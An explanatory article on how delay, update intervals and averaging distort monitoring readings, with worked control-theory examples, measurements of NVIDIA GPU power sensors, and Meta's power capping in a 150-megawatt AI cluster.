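# Stale and Averaged Monitoring Signals in AI Control and Oversight

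## How delay, update intervals and averaging distort a reading

Programs that run machines, and the people or programs that supervise AI systems, base their decisions on measurements that arrive late and at intervals. Many of these measurements are averages over a past period. This doesn't matter while the measured quantity is constant, but when it changes faster than the signal, a system can be outside its limits while every figure on the screen is within them. The arithmetic for these effects comes from control theory, signal processing and network engineering, and most of it requires little more than school algebra.

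A controller might keep a computing cluster's power draw under a limit. The power meters send it a reading every second, and it slows the processors if the reading gets too close to the limit. But each reading is half a second old when it arrives, and it is an average over seven seconds. If a large job has just started, the cluster may already be over the limit while the reading is still well below it.

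An overseer can also be a program, such as a runtime monitor, which checks the behaviour of a running system against written rules. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) builds one for an autonomous drone in shared airspace. It computes the distance to each nearby aircraft and warns the drone when an aircraft is close and has kept approaching for more than five seconds. At a closing speed of 40 metres per second, the aircraft gets 200 metres closer in those five seconds. The monitor also declares an aircraft out of range if position reports for it stop. This works if reports stop only when an aircraft is far away, but a nearby aircraft with a broken transmitter would also be declared out of range.

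Both decide on old numbers, and the following terms describe how old those numbers are. A *reading* is a measured value as it reaches the person or system that decides on it. *Telemetry* means measurements that a system sends automatically to its monitor or controller. The *delay* is the time from taking a measurement to its arrival at the decision-maker, and the *update interval* is the time between one new reading and the next. The *age* of a reading is the time from the moment it describes to its use. A reading is *stale* once it is so old that the state it describes may no longer hold. The *averaging window* is the past period that an average covers, and a *trailing average* (or sliding-window average) covers the most recent window and moves forward with the clock. The age of an averaged reading is counted here from the end of the window, so it does not include the lag that averaging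 adds.

### The age of a periodic reading

Suppose a meter takes a measurement every T seconds and each reading takes d seconds to arrive. A reading is d seconds old when it arrives and d + T seconds old when the next one replaces it. Its age rises steadily between those two values, so the average age is d + T/2. With a delay of 0.5 s and an update interval of 1 s, the cluster's controller always works from a reading between 0.5 s and 1.5 s old, and 1 s old on average.

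Network researchers study this quantity under the name "age of information". The work grew out of simulations of cars that broadcast safety messages to one another, and Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, survey what came of it. Their general formula lets the update interval Y and the delay D vary at random:

average age = (E[YD] + E[Y²]/2) / E[Y]

where E[ ] stands for the long-run average. Put in a constant interval T and a constant delay d and it collapses to d + T/2. The square is the part worth noticing. If updates come after 0.2 s and 1.8 s in turn, the average interval is still one second, but the average age rises from d + 0.5 to d + 0.82 seconds, because the clock spends most of its time inside the long gaps. The worst age rises to d + 1.8.

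Fully random update timing makes a reading staler on average than regular timing at the same average rate. *How Far Back in Time a Digital Twin Reflects the State* (Cosandal and Ulukus, 2026) models a sensor that takes a new sample whenever the last transmission finishes, with exponentially distributed transmission times that average 1/λ. The average age of the reading is 2/λ, compared with 1.5/λ if every transmission took exactly 1/λ. So a dashboard labelled "one update per second" may be a third staler if its updates are randomly timed than if they arrive at regular intervals.

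More frequent updates make readings fresher only while the channel can keep up. A source that sends as fast as it can fills the queue in front of the receiver, so the receiver gets frequent readings that have all been delayed. Yates and colleagues point out that a lower update rate gives fresher information in this situation. If the rate is too low, however, the gaps between updates again become the main cause of staleness.

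A reading's age also doesn't show whether it is wrong. Zanni, Assaad and Soleymani (2026), in *Age of Incorrect Information for Pull-Based State Estimation of General Markov Sources*, note that an old update may still be accurate if nothing has changed, while a recent one may already be false. The age of incorrect information is zero while the monitor's estimate is correct and increases for as long as it is wrong. Cosandal and Ulukus propose another measure, the "age of staleness", which is the time since the monitor's current estimate was last true.

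The following example shows how three measures of staleness can differ. A monitor shows the status "normal" from a sample taken at noon. The true status changes to "degraded" at 12:04. A sample taken at 12:05 records the change but doesn't reach the monitor until 12:09, one minute after the system has failed. At 12:10 the monitor shows "degraded". That reading is five minutes old, the monitor has been wrong for six minutes, and the status it shows stopped being true two minutes ago. The measure that matters to an overseer depends on the decision, but only the age of the reading is easily computed from timestamps, because the other two require knowing the true state.

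### The error on a rising quantity

For a quantity that rises at a steady rate r, the effect of age is plain multiplication: a reading of age a is too low by ra. Averaging adds to this. On a straight line, the average over a window equals the value at the middle of the window, which lies W/2 seconds before its end. The shortfall is therefore r(a + W/2), and it is largest just before a new reading arrives, when a = d + T:

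worst error = r(d + T + W/2)

Suppose the cluster's power climbs at 10 kW per second, with a delay d = 0.5 s, an update interval T = 1 s and an averaging window W = 7 s. (A 7-second window also matters for the power limits of a 150-megawatt AI cluster.) The worst error is 10 × (0.5 + 1 + 3.5) = 50 kW, of which the delay contributes 5 kW, the update interval 10 kW and the averaging 35 kW. Halving the network delay would reduce the worst error by 2.5 kW, while cutting the window to 1 s would reduce it by 30 kW.

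The same 50 kW is the *safety margin* the controller must keep between the reported value and the limit. Suppose the limit is 1,000 kW and the program slows the processors at any reading of 950 kW or more. When a reading of 949.9 kW arrives, the true draw is already 40 kW higher, at 989.9 kW, but the program does nothing because the reading is below its threshold. The next reading arrives one second later and crosses the threshold, by which time the true draw is 999.9 kW, just under the limit. If the threshold were 960 kW, a reading of 959.9 kW would let the true draw reach 1,009.9 kW before the program acted.

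This calculation assumes that the processors slow down at once. If they need two seconds to respond, the margin grows by another 20 kW. It also assumes that power can climb no faster than 10 kW per second. That figure is probably the least reliable input, because it is an estimate from past behaviour and the next workload may be different. The error reaches the full 50 kW only if the climb lasts at least d + T + W = 8.5 seconds. A shorter climb from a flat start produces a smaller error.

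The margin that guards against a ramp takes up 5 per cent of the cluster's capacity even on days when power barely moves and the reading is almost exactly right. When power falls, the reading is too high instead of too low, which is harmless for an upper limit but would be a problem for a lower one.

Yates and colleagues give two other cases from estimation theory. As a reading ages, the estimation error levels off at a finite value if the system returns to equilibrium on its own, but grows exponentially if the system moves away from equilibrium. A reading ten seconds old may be good enough for the temperature of a large water tank but useless for a pole balanced on a fingertip.

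### What an average hides

A ramp eventually shows up in the average, but a short spike may hardly show up at all. If a quantity jumps by h for s seconds, and s is shorter than the window W, the trailing average rises by only hs/W. A 200 kW spike that lasts 0.7 s appears in a seven-second average as a 20 kW bump. The bump also has the wrong shape, because the average takes 0.7 s to climb, stays up for 6.3 s and then falls as the spike leaves the window. A controller that reacts to the bump is correcting for a spike that is long over.

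Averaging preserves total energy. A spike of 200 kW for 0.7 s and a bump of 20 kW for 7 s both amount to 140 kilojoules. The averaged figure is therefore right for measuring total energy, but it can hide a spike that trips a circuit breaker within half a second. Instantaneous samples avoid this dilution, but a meter that samples once a second misses a 0.7-second spike entirely 30% of the time.

Repeated swings suffer a similar loss, and the size of the loss depends on how fast they are. Let the power swing up and down as a sine wave with f cycles per second. Averaging a sine wave over a window W multiplies its height by

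sin(πfW) / (πfW)

which follows from integrating the wave from one end of the window to the other and dividing by W. For a seven-second window and a swing of 100 kW to either side of the mean, the results are:

| Time for one full swing | Share of the height that survives | Swing shown in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 70 s | 98% | 98 kW |
| 14 s | 64% | 64 kW |
| 7 s | 0% | none |
| 2 s | 9%, upside down | 9 kW |

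At seven seconds, every window contains exactly one full cycle, so the highs cancel the lows and the reading is flat. "Upside down" means the formula gives a negative number, so the average peaks when the middle of its window is in a trough.

In the last row, the 7-second swing vanishes but the 2-second swing does not, so a faster swing does not always fade more than a slower one. *Moving Average Filters*, a chapter of *The Scientist and Engineer's Guide to Digital Signal Processing*, gives the version of the formula for separate samples as sin(πfM) / (M sin(πf)), where M is the number of samples in the average and f is the frequency in cycles per sample. The textbook calls the moving average "ghastly" as a tool for separating fast signals from slow ones.

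Periodic readings can also mislead through *aliasing*, in which sampling too slowly makes a fast swing look like a slower one or hides it altogether. The same effect makes a wagon wheel in a film seem to turn slowly backwards, because the camera takes its pictures a little less than one turn apart. If a power meter samples once a second while the draw swings once every 1.1 seconds, each sample lands one eleventh of a cycle earlier in the swing than the one before. The readings then trace a smooth wave with the full height of the real swing but a tenth of its speed, taking 11 seconds to complete. A controller that tried to counteract this wave would act at the wrong times. If the swing took exactly one second, every sample would land on the same point of it and the readings would show no swing. To avoid aliasing, the meter has to sample more than twice per cycle of the fastest swing present.

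Averaging over seven seconds before sampling shrinks the 1.1-second swing to about 4.5 per cent of its height, and the false slow wave shrinks with it. An operator who shortens the window to get a fresher reading loses some of this protection.

### Correcting on an old reading

Delay makes a reading inaccurate, and when a controller uses that reading to make corrections, the delay can also make the control loop unstable. Each correction changes the quantity being measured, which affects later readings and the corrections based on them.

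The standard small example is a shower. The bather feels water that is too cold and turns the tap, but the warmer water has to travel through the pipe first. The bather still feels cold water, turns the tap further, and some seconds later it all arrives at once. Michiels, in *Delays effects in dynamical systems and networks*, a survey chapter on the control of systems with delay, writes this as

x′(t) = −k x(t − τ)

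Here x is the distance from the target, x′ is the rate at which it changes, τ is the age of the reading, and k is how strongly the controller corrects. With k = 0.5 per second, the controller corrects at a rate of half the *reported* error per second. The loop is stable only if kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57.

The limit is the reading age at which a swing continues forever without growing or shrinking. This happens when the reading is a quarter of a cycle old. As the true error passes through zero, the old reading still shows it at its maximum, so the controller pushes hardest when no push is needed. The error then swings equally far in the other direction. For a wave that satisfies the equation, the angular frequency is k radians per second. A quarter of a cycle is π/2 radians, so the critical age is π/(2k) seconds.

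Two worked cases show either side of the line. A cluster draws 100 kW more than its target, and the reading is always 2 seconds old. (The sawtooth is left out for the moment.)

With k = 0.5 per second, kτ is 1. For the first two seconds the reading is 100 kW, so the controller cuts the draw by 50 kW per second, and the true excess reaches zero at t = 2 s. The reading is still 100 kW then, so the controller keeps cutting, and at t = 4 s the draw is 50 kW below target. It then recovers and overshoots to about 24 kW above target at 8.7 s. Each swing is roughly half the size of the one before, so the draw eventually settles at the target.

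Doubling k to 1 per second, with everything else unchanged, raises kτ to 2. The controller now removes 100 kW per second, so the true excess is gone after one second, and two seconds later the draw is 150 kW below target. The next swing peaks at about 208 kW above target, at 6.8 s. Each swing is larger than the last until some physical limit stops the growth.

*Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) describes how the error in this loop behaves at each value of kτ. Up to 1/e, about 0.37, the error shrinks smoothly with no overshoot. Between 0.37 and 1.57 it swings and dies down. At 1.57 it swings forever, and beyond that it grows. Michiels adds that, whatever k the designer picks, the error cannot shrink at an exponential rate faster than 1/τ. If the reading is two seconds old, the best controller of this kind needs about two seconds to cut the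 error to 37 per cent. These limits assume that the quantity would stay put if left alone, and they tighten if it tends to run away by itself.

*Stability and Control of Functional Differential Equations*, an undated text on the same mathematics, says that "any bather will get scalded if sufficiently impatient". It explains that the temperature at the shower head is an incomplete description of the system because it leaves out the water already in the pipe. A controller can avoid much of this overcorrection by keeping track of its own recent corrections and adding their expected effect to the last reading, which is the idea behind prediction.

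Most real readings refresh periodically, so their age rises between refreshes and then drops, and the π/2 rule has to be applied with care. *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) includes the case of a reading that refreshes once per time unit with no delay. The controller acts on the same value throughout each interval, so the error goes from x to x(1 − k), which shrinks as long as k is below 2. Applying the π/2 rule to the average age of half a unit would allow k up to 3.14, well into the unstable range. Applying it to the maximum age of one unit gives a limit of 1.57, which is a bit too strict but stable, so a designer who has to guess should use the maximum age.

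A trailing average inside the loop acts like a spread of delays, because it mixes values from d to d + W seconds ago, with a mean delay of d + W/2. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (Bernard, 2009) proves that a loop with spread-out delays is stable whenever a loop with one fixed delay of the same mean is. A loop with a continuously refreshed average is therefore stable if k(d + W/2) < π/2. With d = 0.5 s and W = 7 s, the mean delay is 4 seconds, and any k below 0.39 per second is stable. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Solving the equation for these numbers puts the true limit at about 0.55 per second, because averaging also weakens the oscillation that would otherwise sustain itself. With an unaveraged reading half a second old, the controller could use any k up to 3.14 per second, nearly six times that limit.

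### Noise, false alarms and the choice of window

Despite these distortions, people average readings because sensors are noisy. A controller that reacts to every fluctuation makes needless corrections or raises false alarms.

Averaging reduces random noise by the square root of the number of samples, so averaging a hundred samples cuts it by a factor of ten. This holds when the samples' errors are independent. If a meter reads 3 per cent low because of poor calibration, every sample shares that error and averaging does not reduce it.

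Suppose the cluster's meter takes ten samples a second, each with a normally distributed random error whose standard deviation is 20 kW, and the program raises an alarm at 40 kW above the normal level. If the program checks one raw sample each second, 2.3 per cent of them will cross the line by chance. That is about 80 false alarms an hour, too many for the alarm to be useful. A seven-second average contains 70 samples, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 2.4 kW. The alarm line is then almost 17 standard deviations above the normal level, so noise alone will practically never trigger the alarm.

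But averaging also delays the alarm for real faults. *Detection delay* is the time from the start of a fault or harmful action to the alarm. If the draw jumps by 100 kW and stays there, the seven-second average takes 7 × 40/100 = 2.8 seconds to climb by 40 kW, and the reading's own delay and update interval add 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. A 50 kW jump takes 5.6 seconds before those additions. A 100 kW jump that ends within 2.8 seconds never sets off the alarm.

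Weighting the samples differently would not avoid this. According to The Scientist and Engineer's Guide to Digital Signal Processing, no linear filter (a weighted sum of samples) leaves less random noise than the plain moving average for a given sharpness of response to a sudden step. An average centred on the moment of interest would remove the time shift, but half of its samples would have to come from the future, so it works for analysing a log afterwards but not for live control.

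An operator can choose the averaging window by weighing the delay it adds against the noise it removes. In the running example, the controller needs one margin for the ramp, 10 × (0.5 + 1 + W/2) kW, and another for noise. If the noise margin is four standard deviations of the noise left after averaging, the two margins add up as follows.

| Window | Margin for the ramp | Margin for noise | Total |
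|---|---|---|---|
| one sample | 15 kW | 80 kW | 95 kW |
| 1 s | 20 kW | 25 kW | 45 kW |
| 2 s | 25 kW | 18 kW | 43 kW |
| 7 s | 50 kW | 10 kW | 60 kW |
| 30 s | 165 kW | 5 kW | 170 kW |

The best window is a little under two seconds, though one or three seconds would do nearly as well. Even a seven-second window is better than no averaging. A thirty-second window performs very badly, but when little is happening, its smooth line would look the most trustworthy.

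The best window grows with the two-thirds power of the noise and shrinks with the two-thirds power of the ramp rate. If the measured power could climb at 100 kW per second instead of 10, the best window would be 0.4 seconds. An operator who cannot find an acceptable window needs a quieter sensor, a slower ramp, or a second sensor with more recent readings.

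## What GPU power sensors report

An operator choosing an averaging window has to start from the one already built into the sensor. NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), which run many large AI models, have their own power sensors, which engineers read with a command-line program called nvidia-smi or through NVML, the software library beneath it. NVIDIA has published little about how the sensor turns a fluctuating current into a single number. Researchers at the University of Oxford inferred this in a 2023 study, revised in 2024, by running a load of known shape on more than 70 GPUs and comparing it with the readings.

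### Three tests with a known load

The load is a small program that switches the GPU between high and low power, so that a plot of its power looks like a row of square blocks. In the high phase, the GPU repeats a calculation that always returns to its starting number, so the phase can last for any length of time. In the low phase, the GPU idles. For the 20 cards they had physical access to, the Oxford group could also use an external power meter. *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) notes that the meter's own software passes on only ten readings a second, so the group wrote a logger that recorded 5,000 a second.

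To find the update interval, the researchers ran blocks that repeated every 20 ms and measured how long each reading stayed the same. The reading updated every 20 ms on the V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, and every 101 ms on its successor, the A100.

They then raised the power in a single step and held it high for six seconds. On some cards the reading jumped at the next update, at most 100 ms late. On others it climbed in a straight line for one second, as a one-second trailing average would. If a program finishes in a fraction of a second on one of these slower cards, most of its reading may reflect the GPU's activity before the program started.

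To find the averaging window, the researchers ran a square-wave load with the same period as the sensor's update interval. If a sensor averages over the whole interval, its readings should form a flat line halfway between high and low. The readings from the RTX 3090, a consumer card, were flat. The A100's readings swung up and down, so its window had to be shorter than the interval. The researchers calculated the readings that different windows would produce, and a 25 ms window fitted best.

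| Chip and option | New reading every | Each reading averages | Time unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 and the older Pascal cards | 20 ms | 10 ms | 50% |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms | 75% |
| RTX 3090, "instant" | 100 ms | 100 ms | none |
| RTX 3090, "average" | 100 ms | 1 s | none |
| H100, "instant" | 100 ms | 25 ms | 75% |
| H100, "average" | 100 ms | 1 s | probably 75% |
| GH200, GPU activity in "instant" | 100 ms | 20 ms | 80% |

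The Oxford researchers describe the "average" option as a running average of the "instant" one. If that holds on the H100, its one-second "average" combines ten 25 ms windows and leaves out the power drawn between them, making it a less safe choice than its one-second span suggests.

The GH200 combines a GPU and a CPU in one package. Its "instant" power reading includes the CPU, but its "average" reading does not, so the difference between them can't be used to judge how fast power is changing.

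The same option can also mean different things on different driver versions. On the RTX 3090 and related cards, the standard power reading was averaged over one second on drivers released before March 2023, over 100 ms on driver version 530, and over one second again on later drivers. Driver updates alone would therefore have changed the averaging window of the readings a monitoring program received.

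### When the load keeps step with the sensor

If a GPU repeatedly draws 400 W for 25 ms and then 100 W for 75 ms, its true average is (400 × 25 + 100 × 75) / 100 = 175 W. A sensor like the A100's measures power for only 25 ms of every 100 ms. If that window coincides with the burst, every reading is 400 W. Half of the possible alignments miss the burst entirely and give readings of exactly 100 W, and the rest give higher readings, up to 400 W.

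The average over all alignments is 175 W, so readings averaged over many restarts are correct, even though the reading in nearly every individual run is wrong. A longer run doesn't help, because the load repeats in step with the sensor and each reading has the same error. The user can't choose the alignment, because the sensor's cycle starts when the machine boots. The Oxford researchers saw readings from 80 to 200 W for the same program.

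If the cycle took 101 ms instead of 100 ms, the sensor's window would shift by 1 ms relative to the cycle at each reading and cover all of it in about ten seconds. The readings would average close to 175 W over those ten seconds, but individually they would trace a slow wave that is not in the actual power draw (the aliasing described earlier).

To correct for this, the researchers run the program many times and insert a 25 ms pause after every few repetitions, so that each pause shifts the program by a quarter of the sensor's cycle. In the example, the sensor would read 400, 100, 100 and 100 W for four groups of repetitions, which average to 175 W. If the window had started 10 ms into the burst, the readings would be 280, 220, 100 and 100 W, with the same average. In the tests on an A100, the standard deviation of the error for a 100 ms load was as high as 30 per cent without pauses and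 fell below 5 per cent with them. The method requires running the program repeatedly on a test bench, so a controller that monitors live traffic can't use it to correct for the alignment between load and sensor.

Two other corrections deal with lag. When a reading averages the last 100 ms, the researchers shift it back by 100 ms before matching it to the program's activity. They also discard the start of each run. The RTX 3090 takes 250 ms to reach full power, and the idle period takes another second to drop out of its one-second average, so they discard the first 1,250 ms when they use that average.

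The full procedure is to repeat the program 32 times or for at least five seconds, add eight pauses if the sensor has gaps, and run four such trials with random delays between them. On nine test programs, including matrix multiplication and the language model BERT, this cut the average energy error from 39 per cent to just under 5 per cent.

### The 5 per cent that remains

The remaining error appears even under constant loads. The sensor's readings plotted against the external meter's form an almost perfectly straight line, but with the wrong slope, so a card that reads 5 W low at 100 W reads about 20 W low at 400 W. The likely cause is the shunt resistor, which the sensor uses to measure current and which can only be made to a certain tolerance. NVIDIA had claimed a fixed error of ±5 W, but a 5 per cent error at an H100's 700 W is 35 W.

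This error is often harmless. Two programs run on the same card are subject to the same error, so they can be ranked reliably. But one card may read 5 per cent high and another 5 per cent low, in which case the same job would appear to use about 10 per cent more energy on the first. Across thousands of cards these errors may largely cancel out, though the Oxford researchers caution that this is not guaranteed.

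### External meters and newer chips

Van der Vlugt and colleagues built an external power meter that takes 20,000 samples a second and costs less than €100 in parts. They compared it with NVIDIA's own readings on an RTX 4000 Ada, a workstation card from the generation before Blackwell, during a two-second synthetic load. The "instant" readings followed the general shape of the power draw reasonably well but missed short dips between phases of the work. The researchers called the one-second average "completely inadequate" for measuring the energy of a single *kernel*, a small GPU program that typically finishes within a few tens of milliseconds.

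Slow readings can result from how the sensor is designed. On an AMD W7700, the built-in readings closely matched the external meter. However, *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) notes that the averaging window of the sensors on AMD's supercomputer chips is undocumented.

There is much less evidence about Blackwell, the generation after the H100. NVIDIA defines "average power draw" as the average over the last second and "instantaneous power draw" as the last measured value, but doesn't specify how many milliseconds that measurement covers. NVIDIA's *Change Log* for the library records new power features up to driver version 615 but mentions no change to the averaging window. This is weak evidence that the window has stayed the same, because the log covers the programming interface, and the window could change without a change to the interface.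 *Tooling More Tools* (Huo, 2026), a slide deck from July 2026, describes the energy reporting of the RTX 5090, a consumer Blackwell card, as "not particularly well studied" and lists tests with bursty loads as future work.

Researchers are nevertheless publishing energy figures for these chips. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) took 20 power readings a second from one of the eight GPUs in a server and reported their mean for the B200 and B300. If these chips still update every 100 ms, half the readings repeat the one before. If they also still average power over only 25 ms of each 100 ms, the mean covers only a quarter of the run. Neither would matter much for a steady load, but a load that rises and falls in step with the sensor's updates could skew the mean.

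*Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) sampled power ten times a second on one machine and only once a second on the other, to keep the monitoring from slowing the work. The longest gap between samples was 1.04 seconds, which is unlikely to distort the energy total when some requests take several minutes.

Long averages can be estimated from far coarser sampling than that. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) recorded the clock speed and activity of a Blackwell GB200 every second for 50 minutes, then kept only some of the samples. With one sample every 30 seconds, the 95 per cent confidence interval on the efficiency figure was still within 0.22 percentage points, on a value of about 55 per cent. The loads were either steady or switched every ten seconds, and the method estimates a long-run average, so about a hundred samples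 are enough. Samples that sparse could not show what happened in any particular second.

### Counting energy instead of sampling power

Many researchers now avoid power readings and instead use an NVML counter that records the total energy a GPU has consumed. The difference between two counter values is the energy used in between. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the counter because one-second power averages cannot resolve short bursts of text generation. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher et al., 2026) uses it on 208 H100s, polled once a minute. Dividing each difference by 60 seconds gives the average power for the whole minute, whereas a single power reading would cover at most one second of it.

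Researchers disagree about how far to trust the counter. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) calls it "exact for the purpose". *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) considers naive use of it unreliable, because the power sensor on the A100 and H100 samples only about 25 per cent of the runtime. But that finding is about power readings, and the counter may draw on a more complete internal signal.

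*MelT* (2026) found that the counter and sampled power agreed to within 1 per cent and treated this as an independent check. The check is weaker than it looks because both numbers may come from the same sensor, in which case they can agree while missing the same three quarters of the run. The counter reliably covers the time between polls, but it may not cover the time when the sensor isn't measuring. Running the Oxford square wave on a given chip with an external meter attached would show whether it does on that chip.

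### Averages that include the wrong period

Even a perfect sensor can give a misleading figure if the average includes time irrelevant to the decision. *OmniPilot* (Balamurugan and Bush, 2026) describes such a case on a shared cluster at Harvard. The paper's program advises users on GPU type, number of GPUs and numerical precision before they launch a language model. It learns partly from past jobs, for which NVIDIA's monitoring software provides measurements every 60 seconds.

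An average over a whole job includes the start-up phase, when the GPUs have little to do. In one comparison, average power was 132 W and average processor activity was 21 per cent over the whole job, compared with 189 W and 51 per cent while the model was serving requests. These figures would be consistent with the GPUs being idle for about 59 per cent of the job and drawing about 92 W during that time. Sampling more often would not correct the error, because the average would still include the idle time. The remedy is to start the average when serving begins.

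Balamurugan and Bush also give each metric a freshness window and put less weight on measurements older than that. They exclude processor activity from the advice because the model's predictions of it are off by about 96 per cent on average, an error they attribute to the 60-second sampling. They still include predicted power, which has an average error of about 15 per cent.

### Energy bills and power limits

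Most users rely on these readings to decide how to spend money and energy. Engineers use them to choose between versions of a program, and slow sensors make each comparison take longer. *Kareus* (2026), a system that looks for ways to train large models with less energy, runs each piece of work it tests repeatedly for five seconds because the sensor updates only about every 100 ms. With warm-up and cooling, each test takes 13 seconds. Van der Vlugt and colleagues tested 5,120 configurations of a signal-processing program in 38 minutes with their external meter and estimate that the built-in sensor would have needed about two hours.

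In this kind of work, errors that are too high as often as too low average out, and a constant percentage error doesn't change the ranking. Errors are harmful when they favour one option, as when a start-up phase makes short jobs appear to use less energy than they do.

Sensor errors matter more for power limits, because a single peak can trip equipment and only readings that are too low are dangerous. In the 400 W example, a sensor stuck at 100 W would hide every burst from a program enforcing a 300 W limit. A one-second average lags behind sudden changes. If a GPU jumps from 100 to 700 W, the average is only 280 W after 0.3 seconds. The 5 per cent calibration error is easier to handle, because an operator can allow a fixed margin for it.

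Planning also depends on these readings. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) uses NVML power profiles to plan the infrastructure of whole data centres. A planner who used OmniPilot's job average for a server with eight GPUs would allow 1,056 W for the GPUs, but they draw an average of 1,512 W while serving and more at their peaks.

The GPU can limit its power draw without waiting for nvidia-smi. NVIDIA describes a power-management algorithm that keeps the draw under a set ceiling, and an external power brake that can be triggered by, for example, the server's power supply. The Oxford tests measured only the published readings, so they don't show how quickly the algorithm reacts. The danger is greatest where outside software polls those readings to enforce its own limit.

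Power smoothing, which is available on Blackwell and newer devices according to NVIDIA's *Power Smoothing Information*, can also make old readings less dangerous. An operator can set a floor below which power should not drop and a maximum rate at which it may rise or fall. The floor uses extra energy because the chip keeps drawing power when it has little to do. The rate limit replaces the least reliable number in the safety-margin formula, the guess about how fast power can climb, with a value the operator sets.

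If an operator limits the rise in power to 200 W per second on a chip that updates every 100 ms, the worst error of a one-second average is 200 × (0.1 + 0.5) = 120 W per GPU, before any network delay. With a 100 ms average, it is 30 W. Part of the smoothing feature also uses trailing averages to choose between two power floors, and the operator sets the length of those windows too.

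## Power limits in a 150-megawatt AI cluster

Software can enforce a power limit using delayed readings if the equipment it protects can withstand an overload for longer than the delay. Meta relies on this in a 150-megawatt data centre with about 83,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GB200 GPUs. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company measures and limits power there.

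Electricity reaches the GPUs through a tree of devices, each with its own limit. The top level has 60 main switchboards of about 3 MW each. They feed smaller switchboards, which feed power panels of up to 197.5 kW, which feed the racks. The ratings of the panels below a switchboard can add up to more than the switchboard's rating, because the racks rarely all peak together. If they do all peak together and the overload lasts too long, a circuit breaker trips and cuts off everything below it.

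### What the rack meters report

Each rack's power supply contains a metering chip that sends a power value to a small processor every 100 ms. The processor reports a running average over the last second, so each figure combines about ten values. Monitoring software logs the latest figure every few seconds.

If it does so every three seconds, as in one of Meta's tests, the logged averages cover only a third of the time. A half-second burst can fall between two of them and go unrecorded.

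Meta checked the rack readings against an oscilloscope on a rack's input and separate sensors on the power panels. The rack readings were consistently too high. Ardestani and colleagues think the likely causes are differences in averaging and the power supplies' cautious design, which tends to overstate the draw. Overstating the draw is safe but leaves usable capacity idle. Meta couldn't put an oscilloscope on every rack, and a panel sensor measures several racks at once, so the company looked for a way to correct its existing readings.

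The researchers added up the rack readings below a panel, calculated several statistics for each minute and compared them with the panel's own sensor. The maximum was too high, and the 70th percentile gave the smallest error. With one reading every three seconds, the 70th percentile is roughly the 14th lowest of the minute's 20 readings.

The 70th percentile happens to fit Meta's data, but like an average, it can't remove a constant calibration error. It can also understate the mean draw. If a rack draws 40 kW for 45 seconds of a minute and 50 kW for the other 15, the 70th percentile is 40 kW, but the mean is 42.5 kW. A new workload with a different pattern could therefore make the percentile disagree with the panel sensors.

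The percentile is also unaffected by up to 18 seconds of high power in each minute, so a surge that runs from one minute into the next could last 36 seconds without changing either minute's figure.

Meta used the percentile to choose a power limit for the GPUs. It had planned for 960 W per GPU, but in a test with a benchmark model, the 70th percentile of rack power matched the rack's budget at a limit of 1,020 W. Raising the limit improved performance by 2 to 3 per cent. About 30 per cent of readings in such a test therefore exceed the budget. This is tolerable for planning because the readings overstate the draw and breakers withstand short overloads. But to protect the breakers in live operation, Meta needed a signal that responds within seconds.

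### Fitting the average to the breaker

The time a breaker takes to trip depends on the size of the overload. Ardestani and colleagues give these tolerances:

| Device | Draw, as a share of its rating | Time before the breaker trips |
|---|---|---|
| Power panel | 110% | 17 minutes |
| Power panel | 140% | 60 s |
| Main switchboard | 115% | 60 s |
| Main switchboard | 120% | about 45 s |
| Main switchboard | 200% | about 30 s |

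Meta's power-capping program, Dimmer, records each power device's draw every second and averages the last seven values. When the average approaches 97 per cent of the device's limit, Dimmer gradually lowers the power limits of the GPUs that device supplies. Jobs on those GPUs slow down but keep running.

Dimmer ranks jobs by size and cuts power to large training runs last. In synchronous training, every GPU waits for the slowest one, so a deep power cut to a few GPUs slows the entire job. If Dimmer needs to recover P watts from a job with N GPUs, it is better to take P/N watts from each.

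The 3 per cent margin is 90 kW on a 3 MW switchboard, which is too little to keep the draw below the rating at all times. Suppose a reading takes one second to arrive, a new one comes every second, and the GPUs need another second to respond. With a seven-second window, the safety-margin formula gives a lag of 1 + 1 + 3.5 + 1 = 6.5 seconds, so 90 kW covers a rise of only about 14 kW per second. Each main switchboard serves about 1,400 GPUs, and if each GPU drew 100 W more from one second to the next, the total would jump by 140 kW. Dimmer therefore can't prevent every overload, but it can end one before the breaker trips.

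Suppose a main switchboard is running at 90 per cent of its rating when the draw jumps to 120 per cent and stays there. After one sample the average is 94.3 per cent, and after two it is 98.6 per cent, which exceeds the threshold. The readings typically take about a second to reach Dimmer, the calculation takes a few milliseconds, and the servers apply their new limits in less than a second. The first cuts take effect about four seconds after the jump, and the breaker can withstand this overload for about 45 seconds.

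If the draw spikes to 130 per cent for one second and returns to 90, the average rises only to (6 × 90 + 130)/7 = 95.7 per cent, and Dimmer does nothing. That is also the right outcome, because the switchboard can carry twice its rating for about 30 seconds and a reaction would only slow the jobs down. In a test at Meta, the GPUs stayed capped for six minutes after a one-minute surge ended, so reacting to every brief spike could keep them capped for much of the day.

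The following table compares Dimmer's window with a shorter and a longer one, assuming one sample per second.

| Window | Jump from 90% to 120%: average passes 97% after | Jump from 60% to 120%: average passes 97% after | One-second spike from 90% to 130%: highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1 s | 1 s | 130% (cuts power) |
| 7 s | 2 s | 5 s | 95.7% |
| 60 s | 15 s | 38 s | 90.7% |

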